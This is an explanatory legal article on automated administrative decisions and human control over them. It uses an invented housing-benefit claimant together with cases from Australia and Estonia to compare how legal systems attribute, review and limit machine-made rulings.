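# Human control over automated decisions in public administration

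## What an automated administrative decision is

An automated administrative decision is a binding ruling by a public authority on the rights or duties of a particular person or firm, produced wholly or partly by an electronic system. Tax assessments, speeding fines, permits and housing benefits are typical subjects. Some systems do routine calculations that clerks used to do. Others score people with statistical models whose rules nobody wrote out explicitly. Authorities like these systems because they are cheap, run at all hours and handle more cases than staff could. Practice differs a good deal between countries. Ferrari Zumbini's 2026 comparative study, *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, counts China, the United States and Estonia among the most automated administrations, and Germany and Austria among the more cautious.

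Lawyers disagree about whether the law should treat such a system's output as an official's decision, and about how much control a human must keep over it. Both disputes depend on legal terms that are easiest to explain with a case.

### A housing-benefit claim and the law around it

In an invented example, Marit Dahl works part-time, earns 2,000 euros a month before tax and pays 900 euros in rent. She applies for a housing benefit that covers 60 percent of any rent above a quarter of the claimant's income, but pays nothing to anyone who earns more than 2,600 euros. A quarter of Dahl's income is 500 euros and her rent exceeds that by 400, so she should receive 240 euros a month.

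The ruling on whether Dahl gets 240 euros or nothing is an administrative decision. *The Administration and You* (2024), a Council of Europe handbook of administrative law, uses the term mainly for decisions by public authorities on individual measures. It excludes court judgments and matters internal to an authority. The *Glossary of legal terms* from ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, adds that the act must be binding. Both also cover generally applicable rules that authorities issue, such as regulations, but the dispute over automation is mostly about individual decisions like the one on Dahl's claim. Paying Dahl by bank transfer is not a separate decision, because it only carries out the ruling.

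An authority is the public body that the law empowers to take the decision, here a housing authority. An official is a person who acts for the authority, such as Jonas Berg, who handles claims there. When Berg grants a claim in the course of the job, the law treats the grant as the authority's act. Lawyers call this attribution. Separate legal tests determine whether it works the same way when software takes Berg's place.

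The authority also needs legal power to decide, which lawyers call competence. In *The smart Administrative Decision*, a study of Iraqi law, Hussein (2026) describes this power as limited by subject, time and place. Dahl's housing authority cannot assess her income tax or rule on a claim from a district it does not serve. A decision outside those limits is unlawful even if its content is sensible. Software can also exceed them, and Hussein gives the example of a system whose programming lets it go beyond the powers of the authority that runs it, or issue decisions on behalf of a body that has no power to make them.

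Discretion is the freedom the law leaves an authority to choose between several lawful outcomes. Dahl's formula leaves none. If the statute also let the authority pay more in cases of particular hardship, Berg could lawfully grant or refuse the supplement, within limits, and two careful officials might decide differently. Automation can change when somebody makes such a choice. Ferrari Zumbini discusses a municipality that commissions an algorithm to plan its bus routes. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether short journeys, low costs or wide coverage matter most, and if the municipality does not, the programmer will. Rashed (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decision-Making and the Principle of Legality*, makes the same point about systems that handle individual cases, where part of the discretion moves from the moment of decision to the design of the system.

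Authorities must normally give reasons for a decision, meaning the facts and legal rules it rests on. For Dahl, these would be the income and rent figures the authority used, the provision it applied and the calculation. Reasons help her decide whether to object and give a court something to examine. Rashed distinguishes reasons from a technical explanation. An account of how an algorithm reached its result does not explain why the law permits that result in Dahl's case.

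If she does object, she can ask a court to annul (cancel) the decision. ACA-Europe's *Action for annulment* lists breach of the law, lack of competence and abuse of power as examples of grounds, and notes that the claimant must act within a time limit. According to Hussein, the decision must be final, come from an administrative authority and affect the claimant's legal position. A 2004 Council of Europe recommendation on judicial review says a court should at least be able to quash an unlawful decision and, if necessary, send the case back to the authority. If Dahl wins, she might therefore get a new decision rather than an immediate payment.

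In the meantime, the standing of a defective decision depends on its flaw. Under ACA-Europe's *Voidability* entry, procedural irregularities or illegalities open a decision to challenge, though some do not affect its legality or correctness. The *Voidness* entry covers a flaw so fundamental that the decision cannot become final and binding, however much time passes. If a decision from a tampered system is merely open to challenge, Dahl has to notice it and act before the deadline.

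### Sent electronically, calculated by rule, produced by a model

People use "electronic decision" for at least three different things, and Hussein's main service is to pull them apart.

In what Hussein calls an electronic decision, a human decides and the technology only issues the decision or carries it out. For example, Berg reads Dahl's file, works out the amount of 240 euros and sends the letter through an online portal. The portal only delivers the decision, as the postal service did.

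An automated decision, in Hussein's narrower use of the word, comes from conditions that people wrote in advance. A rule-based system applies these conditions in the form "if this, then that". No human intervenes at the moment of decision, and the system cannot adapt to facts its programmers did not foresee. Dahl's formula suits such a system well because the same income and rent will produce 240 euros every time, and anyone who has the rules can check the result by hand.

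Hussein uses the term "smart decision" only for systems that analyse data, draw inferences and weigh several factors, so that part of the evaluation passes from the official to the machine. The clearest case is a learning system, whose behaviour developers derive from data instead of writing it rule by rule. Dahl's authority might train one on old claims to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely a new claim is to contain false information. Nobody can recompute that score from the statute, which contains no such measure.

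Hussein gives the example of allocating flats in a government housing complex, where the system checks the applicant's legal status, family situation and lack of another home. Hussein presents this as a smart decision, but as described it could be a plain list of conditions, which would make it an automated decision by the study's own definitions. The label "AI" on a project is a poor guide to what the software does, and it is safer to ask whether people wrote the conditions or a model derived them.

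That still leaves open what the official does. Ferrari Zumbini uses this second question to sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones. Speed-camera fines are the study's example of full automation, since the machine handles the whole penalty process. In a hybrid decision, an AI system might score an application for social benefits before a human decides. Ferrari Zumbini uses this division alongside the older one between decisions with and without discretion. The handbook similarly distinguishes fully automated decisions, which an authority delegates completely to a system, from partly automated ones, in which the system supports the procedure.

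Applied to Dahl's claim, the two questions give these combinations:

| How the result comes about | An official decides or approves | No official examines the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Official works it out; software only delivers it | Berg calculates 240 euros and sends the letter online | Cannot occur |
| Rule-based system | Software calculates 240 euros; Berg approves | Software calculates 240 euros and issues the grant |
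| Learning system | Model scores the claim at 83; Berg decides whether to refuse | Software refuses every claim with a score above 80 |

In the middle column, Berg may study a claim for half an hour or approve fifty with one click. Rashed's test is how independently the system determines the legal outcome, not whether an official is present, so some of those approvals would count as automated decisions. This is a fair objection to classifying decisions only by whether a human took part. But the test is hard to apply from outside, since the same click can follow careful thought or none. The simpler division is more workable as a starting point. A decision is fully automated if no human examined the individual case, and partly automated if an official issued it after a system had prepared, scored or proposed it. How much the official's involvement matters must then be judged from evidence.

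### The claim in six stages

Dahl's figures are made up, but her claim follows the process of a real scheme, the Norwegian housing allowance, which municipalities run with Husbanken, the state housing bank.

1. Data entry. Dahl fills in an online form with her address, rent and household. In Norway the municipality registers a paper application or approves one that arrives online, according to Husbanken's *Data protection for people applying for housing allowance*. A mistyped rent can enter the file here.

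2. Lookup in registers. The system fetches what other public bodies hold about her. Husbanken draws every month on the population register for names, marital status and addresses, on the tax administration for income and wealth, on the welfare agency for disability status and on the property register for the home. Most of the facts that settle the claim therefore come from databases that the deciding authority does not run. If the tax register shows Dahl's wages twice, her income becomes 4,000 euros and she is over the ceiling.

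3. Application of the rule or model. The software applies the formula to the data, or a learning system computes a score from them.

4. Output. The result is an entry in a database: grant, 240 euros a month. In a partly automated procedure this is where Berg sees it and can replace it with a different decision, which is called an override. In a fully automated one the entry goes straight on.

5. Signature and notice. The authority signs the decision and makes it known to Dahl, with reasons and instructions for appeal. Norwegian claimants can read theirs by logging in to a personal page, as Husbanken's *After you apply* explains, and Herøy kommune, a municipality on the west coast, gives three weeks for an appeal. Notice is more than a courtesy. In most legal systems, the handbook explains, a decision without proper notice is valid but has no legal effect on the person concerned until that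 person receives it.

6. Payment or enforcement. The money goes out, in Norway on the 20th of the month after the application, by the timetable in Stord kommune's *Housing Benefit*. Had the decision gone against Dahl and ordered repayment of earlier benefit, this stage would be debt collection. An appeal normally suspends enforcement unless the law provides otherwise, but she has to know that something is wrong before she can appeal.

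When no official is involved, stages two to five can run in seconds. For monthly benefits, much of the cycle repeats without a new application. Checking can continue after payment. Husbanken may gather further information after it has processed an application, and it passes overpayments on for recovery.

### Tampering, and what a signature can prove

Unlike the accidental errors described so far, sabotage is deliberate damage or alteration to a system by an insider or an outsider. If an employee sabotages the software by lowering the income ceiling from 2,600 euros to 1,600, Dahl loses her benefit even though nobody has touched her file. Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer system. It can be used for sabotage, though some malware only steals data.

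Both can destroy integrity, the property that nobody has altered data, software or decisions without authority. Integrity is different from accuracy. The doubled wages in the tax register are wrong even if nobody tampered with them, and a saboteur could alter a record and happen to make it correct. Authorities protect integrity partly by restricting access and keeping logs. Husbanken, for instance, gives staff access to a person's information only where there is a legal need, and records what employees do on a case so that others can trace it later.

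An electronic signature is data attached to an electronic document that links it to a signer. Cryptographic signatures also show whether anyone has changed the document since it was signed. Hussein describes the signature as one of the technical procedures that identify the body with the power to decide. The signature is added only at stage five, so if someone altered Dahl's income at stage two, the signature on her refusal will still be genuine and will protect the false decision against later changes.

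### Two views of the machine's output

Many lawyers and legislators hold that a system's output should not be equated with an official's decision and that a human must control it. In the strongest version of their argument, a legislature entrusts the power to decide to an authority that acts through identifiable people, who can listen to an objection, notice a circumstance the rule-makers did not foresee and answer for a mistake. On this view, software can do none of this in the sense the law requires, so it produces a result that only a person with the legal power to decide can turn into a decision.

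The risk of sabotage is another reason for this position. Whoever gains control of the data, the rules or the signing step can issue false decisions in the state's name, perhaps thousands before the first complaint, all of them correct in form. If the law treats every output as an official's own decision, the attacker's decisions carry that official's authority. A human must therefore be able to check, correct and stop the system. Rashed holds that relying on algorithms is lawful only if a final human authority answers for adopting their outputs and reviews them where necessary. Italy went further in 2025. Ferrari Zumbini reads its new law as allowing public authorities to use AI only as a support and requiring a human decision-maker in every case.

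On the opposing view, an authority's decision is the same act whatever tool produced it. The authority chose the system, used it within its own field of competence and issued the result under its own name. The legal effect on Dahl is what matters, and she is 240 euros a month better or worse off either way. The Council of Europe reasons that because machines cannot answer for their failures, people should be able to treat an algorithmic decision exactly as if an official had taken it, with the same right to reasons and to appeal. Ferrari Zumbini found no legal system in the comparison that exempts machine-made decisions from court review. If the law did not recognise Dahl's refusal as a decision, she would be without the money and might have nothing to annul. On this view, a decision corrupted by malware is defective, as it would be if Berg had relied on forged payslips, and the law already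 has remedies for defective decisions.

The two views disagree about whose decision it is, but they need not disagree about human control, and Hussein's study combines elements of both. It treats the system as a tool, attributes the decision to the authority, and holds that the decision binds as soon as the system issues it, with no further human act. But it also maintains that a system may not decide without effective human intervention or oversight.

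## How the law decides whose decision it is

Suppose the tax register counts Marit Dahl's wages twice. The software puts her income at 4,000 euros and refuses the benefit, and nobody at the housing authority looks at the claim before the letter goes out. To challenge the refusal, Dahl has to be able to say whose decision it is. This also matters to the authority, because the letter isn't legally binding if the decision can't be attributed to anyone.

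Legal systems differ in how they determine who made an automated decision. Some treat the software as a tool of the authority that runs it. Others require a person to have made the decision and, if nobody did, conclude that there was no decision. A legislature can also specify by statute who counts as the decision-maker, or an administration can keep printing an official's name on letters the official has never seen. Which approach applies matters mainly when the output is wrong.

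### The software as the authority's tool

For Hussein, the system is only a tool, so its output belongs to the authority. But lawyers in this tradition define an administrative decision as an expression of the authority's will, and nobody at the housing authority willed anything about Dahl. Hussein argues that the legislature or the authority expressed its will earlier, when designing and adopting the system, and that the later outputs reflect that will indirectly. On this view, the authority in effect refused Dahl when it approved the software, because it settled then what would happen to anyone with a recorded income above 2,600 euros.

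Estonian courts have reached a similar result in disputes over tree felling. A landowner there files a forest notice, which serves as a logging permit once the Environmental Board registers it. In two cases that the Tallinn Administrative Court decided in December 2022, opponents of felling argued that AI had taken the decisions, which Estonian law does not allow where the authority has discretion. The court answered that an authority stays responsible for the legality and justification of its decision even if a computer program or AI proposed it. Nyman-Metcalf reports this in the Estonian part of *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), which compares how several legal systems would treat the same automated refusal. The facts did not test the principle the court stated about AI, because the Board had used only electronic tools that left its staff free to exercise their discretion.

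A later case came closer to testing it. The Board's system, which Pilving calls an expert system in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*, could issue a permit within seconds of receiving the notice. The Board issued tens of thousands of permits a year. Four of them, from 2021, allowed clear-cutting near the village of Päraküla, in a core area of Estonia's green network, where the law requires the Board to check that felling leaves the network intact. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting the area, so the Board had broad discretion and should have assessed the effects itself, but nobody had programmed the system to do so. A local association sued and lost in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled in its favour on 28 September 2023, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

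The Supreme Court treated algorithmic decisions as administrative acts like any other and applied the general principles of administrative procedure to them, according to Pilving, a member of the court. The permits were the Board's, and they were unlawful because the Board had left out an assessment the law required. Under the ruling, according to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, the authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its system's decisions and must keep the underlying data accurate, complete and up to date. It must also involve a human if the available technology cannot meet the legal requirements.

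This is a sensible result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a will fixed in advance. Whoever designed the felling system had not considered the green network, and nobody considered it when the Board issued the permits, so nobody there ever had a view on the question that mattered. The same problem arises with Dahl's doubled wages, since the authority never meant to refuse people who earn 2,000 euros. The problem is greater with a learning system, because the people who adopt one cannot tell beforehand how it will score a particular claim. Hussein's own account is inconsistent here, because it repeats a view that the electronic intermediary acquires the power to amend or cancel a decision if the legislature has not determined who may do so, which conflicts with treating the intermediary as a tool.

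A university opinion on a bill to amend Estonia's Administrative Procedure Act, *Arvamus Haldusmenetluse seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnoule*, raises a sharper objection. It argues that readers can reconstruct a human decision from its language and legal reasoning, but often cannot tell which considerations decided an automated one. It concludes that an automated decision can be attributed only to the system's design and an abstract program, not to a particular decision-maker. This is a good argument against pretending that an official weighed Dahl's case, but a weaker one against holding the authority to its letter. In Päraküla, the Supreme Court needed no theory of will to hold the Board to its permits; it was enough that the Board ran the system and issued them.

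### A decision as a mental act

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether an official had actually made up his mind. Joseph Pintarich had not filed his tax returns on time for four years. In November 2014 the tax office sent him a statement for 1,156,787.72 Australian dollars, of which about 821,000 was tax and about 335,000 was the general interest charge, which accrues on late tax. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart. He had the legal power to grant it but wrongly believed that he needed a more senior officer's approval for anything above 75,000 dollars.

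Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to take to the bank. According to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay the tax of $821,762.75 in full while the office considered the interest. Celantano then entered some details into one of hundreds of letter templates, and the letter went out from another location without him reading it.

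The letter bore the printed name of a Deputy Commissioner. In it the office agreed to accept 839,115.43 dollars by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" it described as including an estimated amount of interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got in. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on the last day. In May 2015 the office refused most of his request and told him to pay a further 344,604.90 dollars within 14 days. After two more applications it granted a partial remission in May 2016. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had already exercised its power to remit in the December 2014 letter and could not exercise it again.

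All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, as an agreement to settle the whole debt for the lump sum. Two of them, Moshinsky and Derrington, nevertheless dismissed his appeal. They held that a decision to remit interest requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, and an outward act that then expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano, the only person considering the request, had not reached a conclusion.

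Justice Kerr dissented. The majority had taken their two elements from a refugee tribunal case in which a member had clearly made up his mind and the only dispute was whether the decision had become final. Kerr accepted the elements as a fair description of what usually happens but not as a test for every case. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, on a request his office had assigned to him. If he had dictated a letter, got it back with a mistake and signed it unread, it would still have been a decision. Similarly, a court order that fails to express what the judge intended remains a decision until somebody corrects it.

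Kerr also had practical objections. The tax office stood by the part of the letter that fixed the payment date but disowned the part about interest. The bank had lent money on the basis of the same letter. If an authority can retract a letter by pointing to what its officer was thinking, recipients cannot know which letters are safe to rely on.

The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and create uncertainty. They answered that the facts were unusual, that an authority would normally need evidence to show that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion, and that this letter was open to more than one reading. They also refused to let Pintarich argue contract or estoppel (the rule that can hold people to statements that others have relied on) because he had raised both too late. So the case does not establish that people in his position have no remedy.

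Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, doubts that such facts will stay unusual, because agencies are automating more of their work. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it thought the prospects of success were insufficient. Huggins regards this as a missed opportunity to reconsider what counts as a decision. When senators later asked the tax commissioners whether people could still rely on the office's letters, one commissioner promised to take steps to ensure that people could.

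On the facts of the case, Kerr's argument is stronger. Pintarich could not know what Celantano intended, and the office could have prevented the problem by reading its own letter. The majority's test does keep the public from losing about $335,000 through a stray sentence in a template when no official meant to give the money up. But a power to correct mistakes, with some protection for people who have relied on them, would do the same without denying that there was a decision.

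A person triggered the letter in *Pintarich*, and the dispute was over the difference between what he intended and what the letter said. In a fully automated system, there is no intention to compare with the output. If the majority's test applied there without exception, Dahl's refusal would not count as a decision at all, even a wrong one, and neither would any correct grant the software issued that day. Kerr anticipated this problem and wrote that the law must recognise that decisions can now occur without human mental input.

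Someone who accepts the majority's test could reply, as Hussein does, that the mental process took place when people wrote the rules. But somebody had also written the tax office's template, and the majority gave that person's thinking no weight because they required a conclusion on Pintarich's own request. However, they accepted that their general statement might not suit every issue, and the case involved a discretionary power, which gave an officer something to think about. It is unclear whether they would have required a mental process for a fixed formula like Dahl's.

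### Naming the author by statute

A legislature can avoid this problem with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named office-holder. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated in March 2026, sets out how Australian departments should prepare one. A system that itself makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express legislative authority. Because administrative law requires someone to be accountable, the legislation must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility for the decision. Drafters typically do this by providing that the system's decision "is taken to be made by" the nominee.

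The nominee is usually the minister, the head of the department or agency or, if an entity has its own legal personality, the entity itself. The last option fits poorly with the demand for a natural person. The note advises checking who already holds the power to decide under the legislation and nominating that person or entity.

In his dissent, Kerr cites one such clause, section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011. As he describes it, the Act explicitly provides for computer programs to make decisions that stand as those of a government agency. If a program refuses to register a name, the applicant can treat the refusal as the agency's own, and nobody has to prove that an employee considered it. Kerr called such schemes uncommon, but Huggins cites a journalist's July 2017 count of 29 provisions, covering 11 federal agencies, that let computers make decisions on behalf of the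 responsible officer.

An equivalent clause for Dahl might provide that a refusal produced by the benefit system counts as a refusal by the Director of Housing, even though the Director has never heard of her. Dahl would then know whose decision to challenge, and the Director could not avoid the challenge by saying that nobody reached a conclusion. If such a clause had covered its letters, the Australian tax office would probably have lost its main argument against Pintarich.

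A clause like this settles who made the decision, but not whether it was right. The doubling of Dahl's wages counts as the Director's error of fact, which a court or tribunal can examine like any other. The Director may also be able to replace the refusal with a different decision. The guidance warns departments to work out how such substitutions fit with the ordinary appeal system, including whether the new decision is open to merits review, in which a tribunal considers the whole case afresh. Otherwise, Dahl could appeal against the first refusal, receive a second one during the appeal and have to establish which one she is challenging.

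The clause also works less well the more judgement a power involves. When a decision follows a formula, the clause attributes the result of a calculation to the Director, which is harmless. But many statutes let an authority act only if it is "satisfied" of something. The interest provision in *Pintarich*, for example, let the Commissioner remit interest in some cases if satisfied that this was fair and reasonable. A deeming clause covering such a power would attribute to an office-holder a judgement that no human had made, and in a busy system it would do so thousands of times a year. The guidance lists large numbers of inaccurate decisions in a short period among the risks of automation, and the clause would make all of them the Director's decisions.

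The clause's scope depends on its wording. "A decision made by operation of the system" clearly covers the output of software working as its designers intended, but it may not cover the output of a program that has crashed halfway through a calculation or that an intruder has rewritten. The guidance does not address these cases, although a drafter could.

### A nominal human author

An authority can also keep its existing forms, which name an official as the author regardless of who or what produced the contents. In Polish legal scholarship, Sibiga calls this the "fiction of the human factor".

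The papers in *Pintarich* show how normal it is, even when humans do the work, for a letter to go out in the name of an official who had little part in the decision. The December 2014 letter had a Deputy Commissioner's signature block but no signature, which made no legal difference under the tax regulations. The trial judge found no evidence that the Deputy Commissioner had personally decided anything about the request. The refusal of May 2015 went out in the name of another Deputy Commissioner, who had played little visible part in deciding it. It carried a signature and the words "Per (Ian Celantano)", and a more senior officer had approved Celantano's recommendation. Large administrations could hardly function otherwise. But there was a chain of delegation from the named official to people who had read the file, and Pintarich's lawyers could question Celantano in court.

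If software refuses Dahl's claim and the letter ends with Jonas Berg's name, tracing the decision back from his name doesn't lead to a person who made it. The convention is still useful, because rules that require a named official and a signature keep working without new legislation, and Dahl has somebody to telephone. But she will reasonably assume that Berg has seen her payslips. She may use her objection to dispute his judgement when she should be asking where the figure of 4,000 euros came from, and Berg may know no more about it than she does.

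French law, by contrast, requires an authority to state explicitly when an individual decision rests on algorithmic processing, according to Lanna, who wrote the French part of the chapter by Zußner and Wang. On request, the authority must also explain which data it used, where they came from, how the system weighted them and how far the processing contributed to the result. In France, Dahl would therefore learn that software had been used and could trace the error to the tax register. Hussein reports that France's Council of State, which advises the government and is the highest administrative court, proposed in 2014 to accept automated decisions if the human intervention in them was more than a formality, a condition that a printed name alone would not meet.

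### Void, voidable or never made

A defective output may be voidable or void, or it may never have been a decision. The tax office said its letter to Pintarich was never a decision.

Most faulty outputs are probably voidable. Hussein classifies an error in the data or the algorithm as a flaw of cause, rather than of form or procedure, if it affected the result. Cause means the facts and law on which a decision rests, and such an error means the authority acted on untrue facts or analysed them wrongly. A court can annul such a decision. Dahl's refusal is a clear example, and it would be just as defective if Berg had misread a payslip.

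According to Lanna, claimants under French law have been able since 1 July 2020 to invoke the nullity of a decision based on algorithmic processing if the authority left out the required statement about the algorithm. This helps people who cannot see inside the system, because a missing statement is much easier to prove than a programming error. It also means that a correct refusal can be annulled because it lacks the statement, while an incorrect refusal that includes it stands until somebody finds the mistake.

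It is sometimes unclear whether an automated system has decided anything. In their chapter, Zußner and Wang ask lawyers about a restaurant owner, Mrs Ratatouille, who applies online for a 5,000-euro pandemic bonus. The platform blocks her application and tells her that she is not eligible, without giving reasons. Zußner thinks that in Austria the block would count as an official notification refusing the bonus. Mrs Ratatouille could then appeal to an administrative court, which would establish the facts and decide for itself whether she was entitled to the bonus. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer are less sure about Germany, where she could object only to an administrative act, which must bindingly determine somebody's rights or duties. The message on her screen could be read as mere information, so automated refusals may be harder to contest the more casually an authority words them.

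Pilving describes an Estonian dispute in which the system blocked an application before it could be refused. A man named Tammer tried to renew his weapons permit through a police portal, which would not accept the application without a psychiatrist's certificate. Long waiting lists kept him from getting one in time. The Supreme Court excused his late application because the law requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing papers. The majority still did not consider the portal's design unlawful, but a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them. If Dahl's form had blocked her from continuing because her income was "too high", she would have needed a similar remedy, because there would have been no decision to annul.

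*Pintarich* could also have been decided on whether the decision was void. Australian case law sometimes allows an authority to treat its own seriously flawed decision as no decision in law and to decide again. The Deputy Commissioner's lawyers chose not to argue this and maintained that there had never been even a purported decision, meaning one that appears valid. Kerr thought the distinction important because many invalid decisions have practical effects until a court sets them aside. He accepted that some documents are not even purported decisions, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher. An intruder who forges a notice in the authority's own format also has no power to issue it, but the recipient cannot tell that it is forged.

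Much depends on who can rely on the defect. Treating a refusal as "no decision" seems to protect Dahl, because the refusal then doesn't bind her, but the same reasoning lets the authority go back on a grant. In *Pintarich*, the authority said there was no decision. Three and a half years of dispute followed, and the citizen paid the costs.

### When the time for appeal begins

A voidable decision can no longer be challenged once the deadline passes, so it matters when the time limit starts. Automated systems make the start date harder to determine because the result may be stored in a database, or appear on a web page, long before the person concerned knows about it.

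Estonia's Supreme Court dealt with this in another felling dispute, summarised in Riigikohus' *Keskkonnaühendus vaidlustas Elva metsa raieload tähtaegselt* (2022). On 16 December 2021 the Environmental Board issued a permit to clear-cut two hectares in the municipality of Elva. An environmental association went to court on 21 January 2022, 36 days later. The usual limit is 30 days, but the court held that the association was in time. Publishing the permit in a public register did not start the 30 days for a group that the Board had not notified directly. The court instead asked whether the group had delayed unreasonably after learning of the permit. It added that if the state wanted a shorter period, it should make the information more accessible to environmental groups.

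In Päraküla, the Supreme Court held that the Board had acted unlawfully by not telling the public about the forest notices before it issued the permits. It said that in future an entry in the information system would be enough notice, with perhaps a week or ten days for objections. The two rulings are compatible. Interested people can learn from a register that a decision is coming, but publication there does not necessarily set the deadline for challenging the decision.

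Dahl is in a better position than the association because the refusal is addressed to her and the authority has to notify her. If it places the letter on her personal page, her three weeks to appeal should run from proper notice, not from when the software recorded the refusal. A deeming clause does not change that, because it determines only whose decision it is. On the *Pintarich* majority's view, there might be no deadline, but only because there would be nothing to appeal against. Her claim would still be pending, and she would have to press the authority to decide it.

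Pintarich also faced a related problem with notice. In its May 2016 decision, the tax office argued that he should have realised he still owed the interest, because his account statements for December, January and February showed a growing balance. So the office expected him to believe its routine statements over its letter, although he could not tell from the documents themselves which to trust.

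### Who answers personally

Attribution determines which public body must defend a decision, but it does not by itself require any particular official to pay damages or face punishment for it.

The question of whose decision it is matters especially in Finland, because section 118 of the constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions and lets people who suffer from an unlawful act request punishment and damages. That presupposes an action by an official. If nobody acted, as Dahl claims, any personal responsibility would have to attach to earlier work, such as approving the rules, testing the software or deciding to put it into use. The Estonian university opinion similarly argues that attaching responsibility only to the system's design weakens responsibility for the individual decision, and it calls for separate rules on that responsibility.

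Iraq has no such rules. Hussein notes that its legislation does not distinguish human errors from technical ones or settle whether the authority, the designer or the programmer bears the consequences. Hussein argues that the authority remains responsible, however many firms helped to build the system, because it chose to adopt it. Hidden defects, such as discriminatory treatment or secret transfers of data, can also make the designer and the software engineer liable.

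The Australian guidance gives the nominated person "ultimate responsibility for the decision". It is concerned with accountability under administrative law and does not discuss personal liability, such as damages or discipline. It would be harsh to punish a department head for ten thousand identical errors that began with a mistake in another agency's register. A nominal author such as Berg would be in a worse position, because if the law held him responsible for the decision that carries his name, he would answer for a refusal he had no chance to prevent. But if the law did not hold him responsible, his printed name would give Dahl no added protection, only the appearance that someone was responsible.

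In the decided cases, institutions and citizens bore the consequences. Estonia's Environmental Board had to pay 19,000 euros of the Päraküla association's costs. Pintarich had to pay the tax office's costs as well as his own. The judgment imposed nothing on Celantano, who gave evidence about a letter he had not read.

### Dahl's claim under each approach

The approaches differ most over a mistake in Dahl's favour and least over the refusal. Suppose the software correctly calculates 240 euros, but a faulty template prints 420, and Dahl relies on the letter when signing a lease.

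| Approach | The refusal based on doubled wages | The letter that promises 420 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Software as the authority's tool | The authority's decision; Dahl can have it annulled for an error of fact | The authority's decision until it lawfully corrects it |
| Human mental process required | Possibly no decision; Dahl's claim is still pending | Possibly no decision; the authority can say that nobody concluded she should get 420 |
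| Deeming clause | The Director's decision; Dahl can challenge it in the usual way | The Director's decision, if the clause covers the letter and not only the calculation |
| Nominal human author | Berg's on paper; a court will treat it as the authority's or look for what Berg actually did | The same, and Berg's evidence that he never saw the letter may help the authority |

Under every approach that recognises a decision, a legal system can still protect public funds by letting the authority withdraw a mistaken grant such as Dahl's 420 euros, perhaps only for the future if the recipient relied on it in good faith. The authority then has to withdraw the grant openly and give reasons, and Dahl can contest the withdrawal. If there was never a decision, the authority can simply start paying 240 euros and ask for the difference back.

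For routine calculations, treating the output as the authority's own decision therefore gives Dahl the most secure position, and a deeming clause is a useful addition where courts require a decision to involve a mental process. But neither requires anyone to check her income. Similarly, the Päraküla permits were the Environmental Board's decisions as soon as the system issued them, even though the Board had not looked at the forest.

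## Which decisions a machine may take alone

At Päraküla, software issued permits that required discretion without anyone exercising it. Many legal systems try to prevent this by testing whether an authority may issue a decision without a human. The test depends mainly on the kind of decision in Germany, on the technology in Italy, and on how the decision affects its recipient in EU data protection law.

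### Germany's two conditions

Germany's general rule is Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. It allows automatic equipment to issue an administrative decision entirely on its own if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgment.

The first condition is that a legal provision must allow the automation, so the administration cannot make this choice itself. Dahl's housing authority would need a provision on housing benefit before it could use a system that refuses claims by itself, even if its director thought the formula simple enough. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany* that the legislature wanted to decide for itself which procedures are suitable. They find only a few practical examples so far, including broadcasting fee notices and motor vehicle registration.

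The second condition excludes two kinds of freedom. Discretion is freedom over the outcome, as when a statute says that an authority "may" pay a supplement. A margin of judgment is freedom in deciding whether a case meets a loosely worded requirement for that outcome. Within limits, the authority's answer is final, and courts check it only in part. Exam grading is the usual German example. If the authority has neither freedom, as with Dahl's 240 euros, lawyers call the decision bound, because the law allows only one outcome on the facts.

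A bound decision can still be hard to automate. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer mention statutes that make a decision depend on a "prevailing public interest". A German court can review that question in full, so the authority has no margin of judgment and the decision counts as bound, yet no program can determine where the public interest lies. Some scholars would therefore read section 35a as excluding such decisions too. That reading would be sensible, but the provision's history does not support it. Conversely, automation may be permissible even where a statute grants discretion by using the word "may", if the authority has already bound that discretion through internal guidelines or the facts leave only one lawful choice.

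A decision that breaches section 35a is usually unlawful but not void. If only the legal authorisation is missing, scholars treat this as a formal error, which a court may disregard. If the software decided something that required discretion, the decision also contains a substantive error and may be void.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 dropped both conditions. It instead requires authorities to check regularly that their decision algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, with easy-to-find contact details. A working telephone number may help someone in Dahl's position more than a statutory definition of discretion. But the Act leaves the authority to judge whether its own system is suitable, which section 35a was meant to prevent.

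### A tax bill and a request to waive it

Section 155(4) of the German tax code, which was the model for the other provisions, allows tax offices to assess tax entirely by automated means unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case.

Suppose Dahl is subject to this rule and to a hypothetical income tax of zero on the first 12,000 euros a year and 20 percent on the rest. She earns 24,000 euros, so she owes 2,400. Her employer has reported her wages, and the statute fixes the rate. An inspector calculating by hand would have to reach the same figure, and if the software produces a different one, Dahl can prove it wrong.

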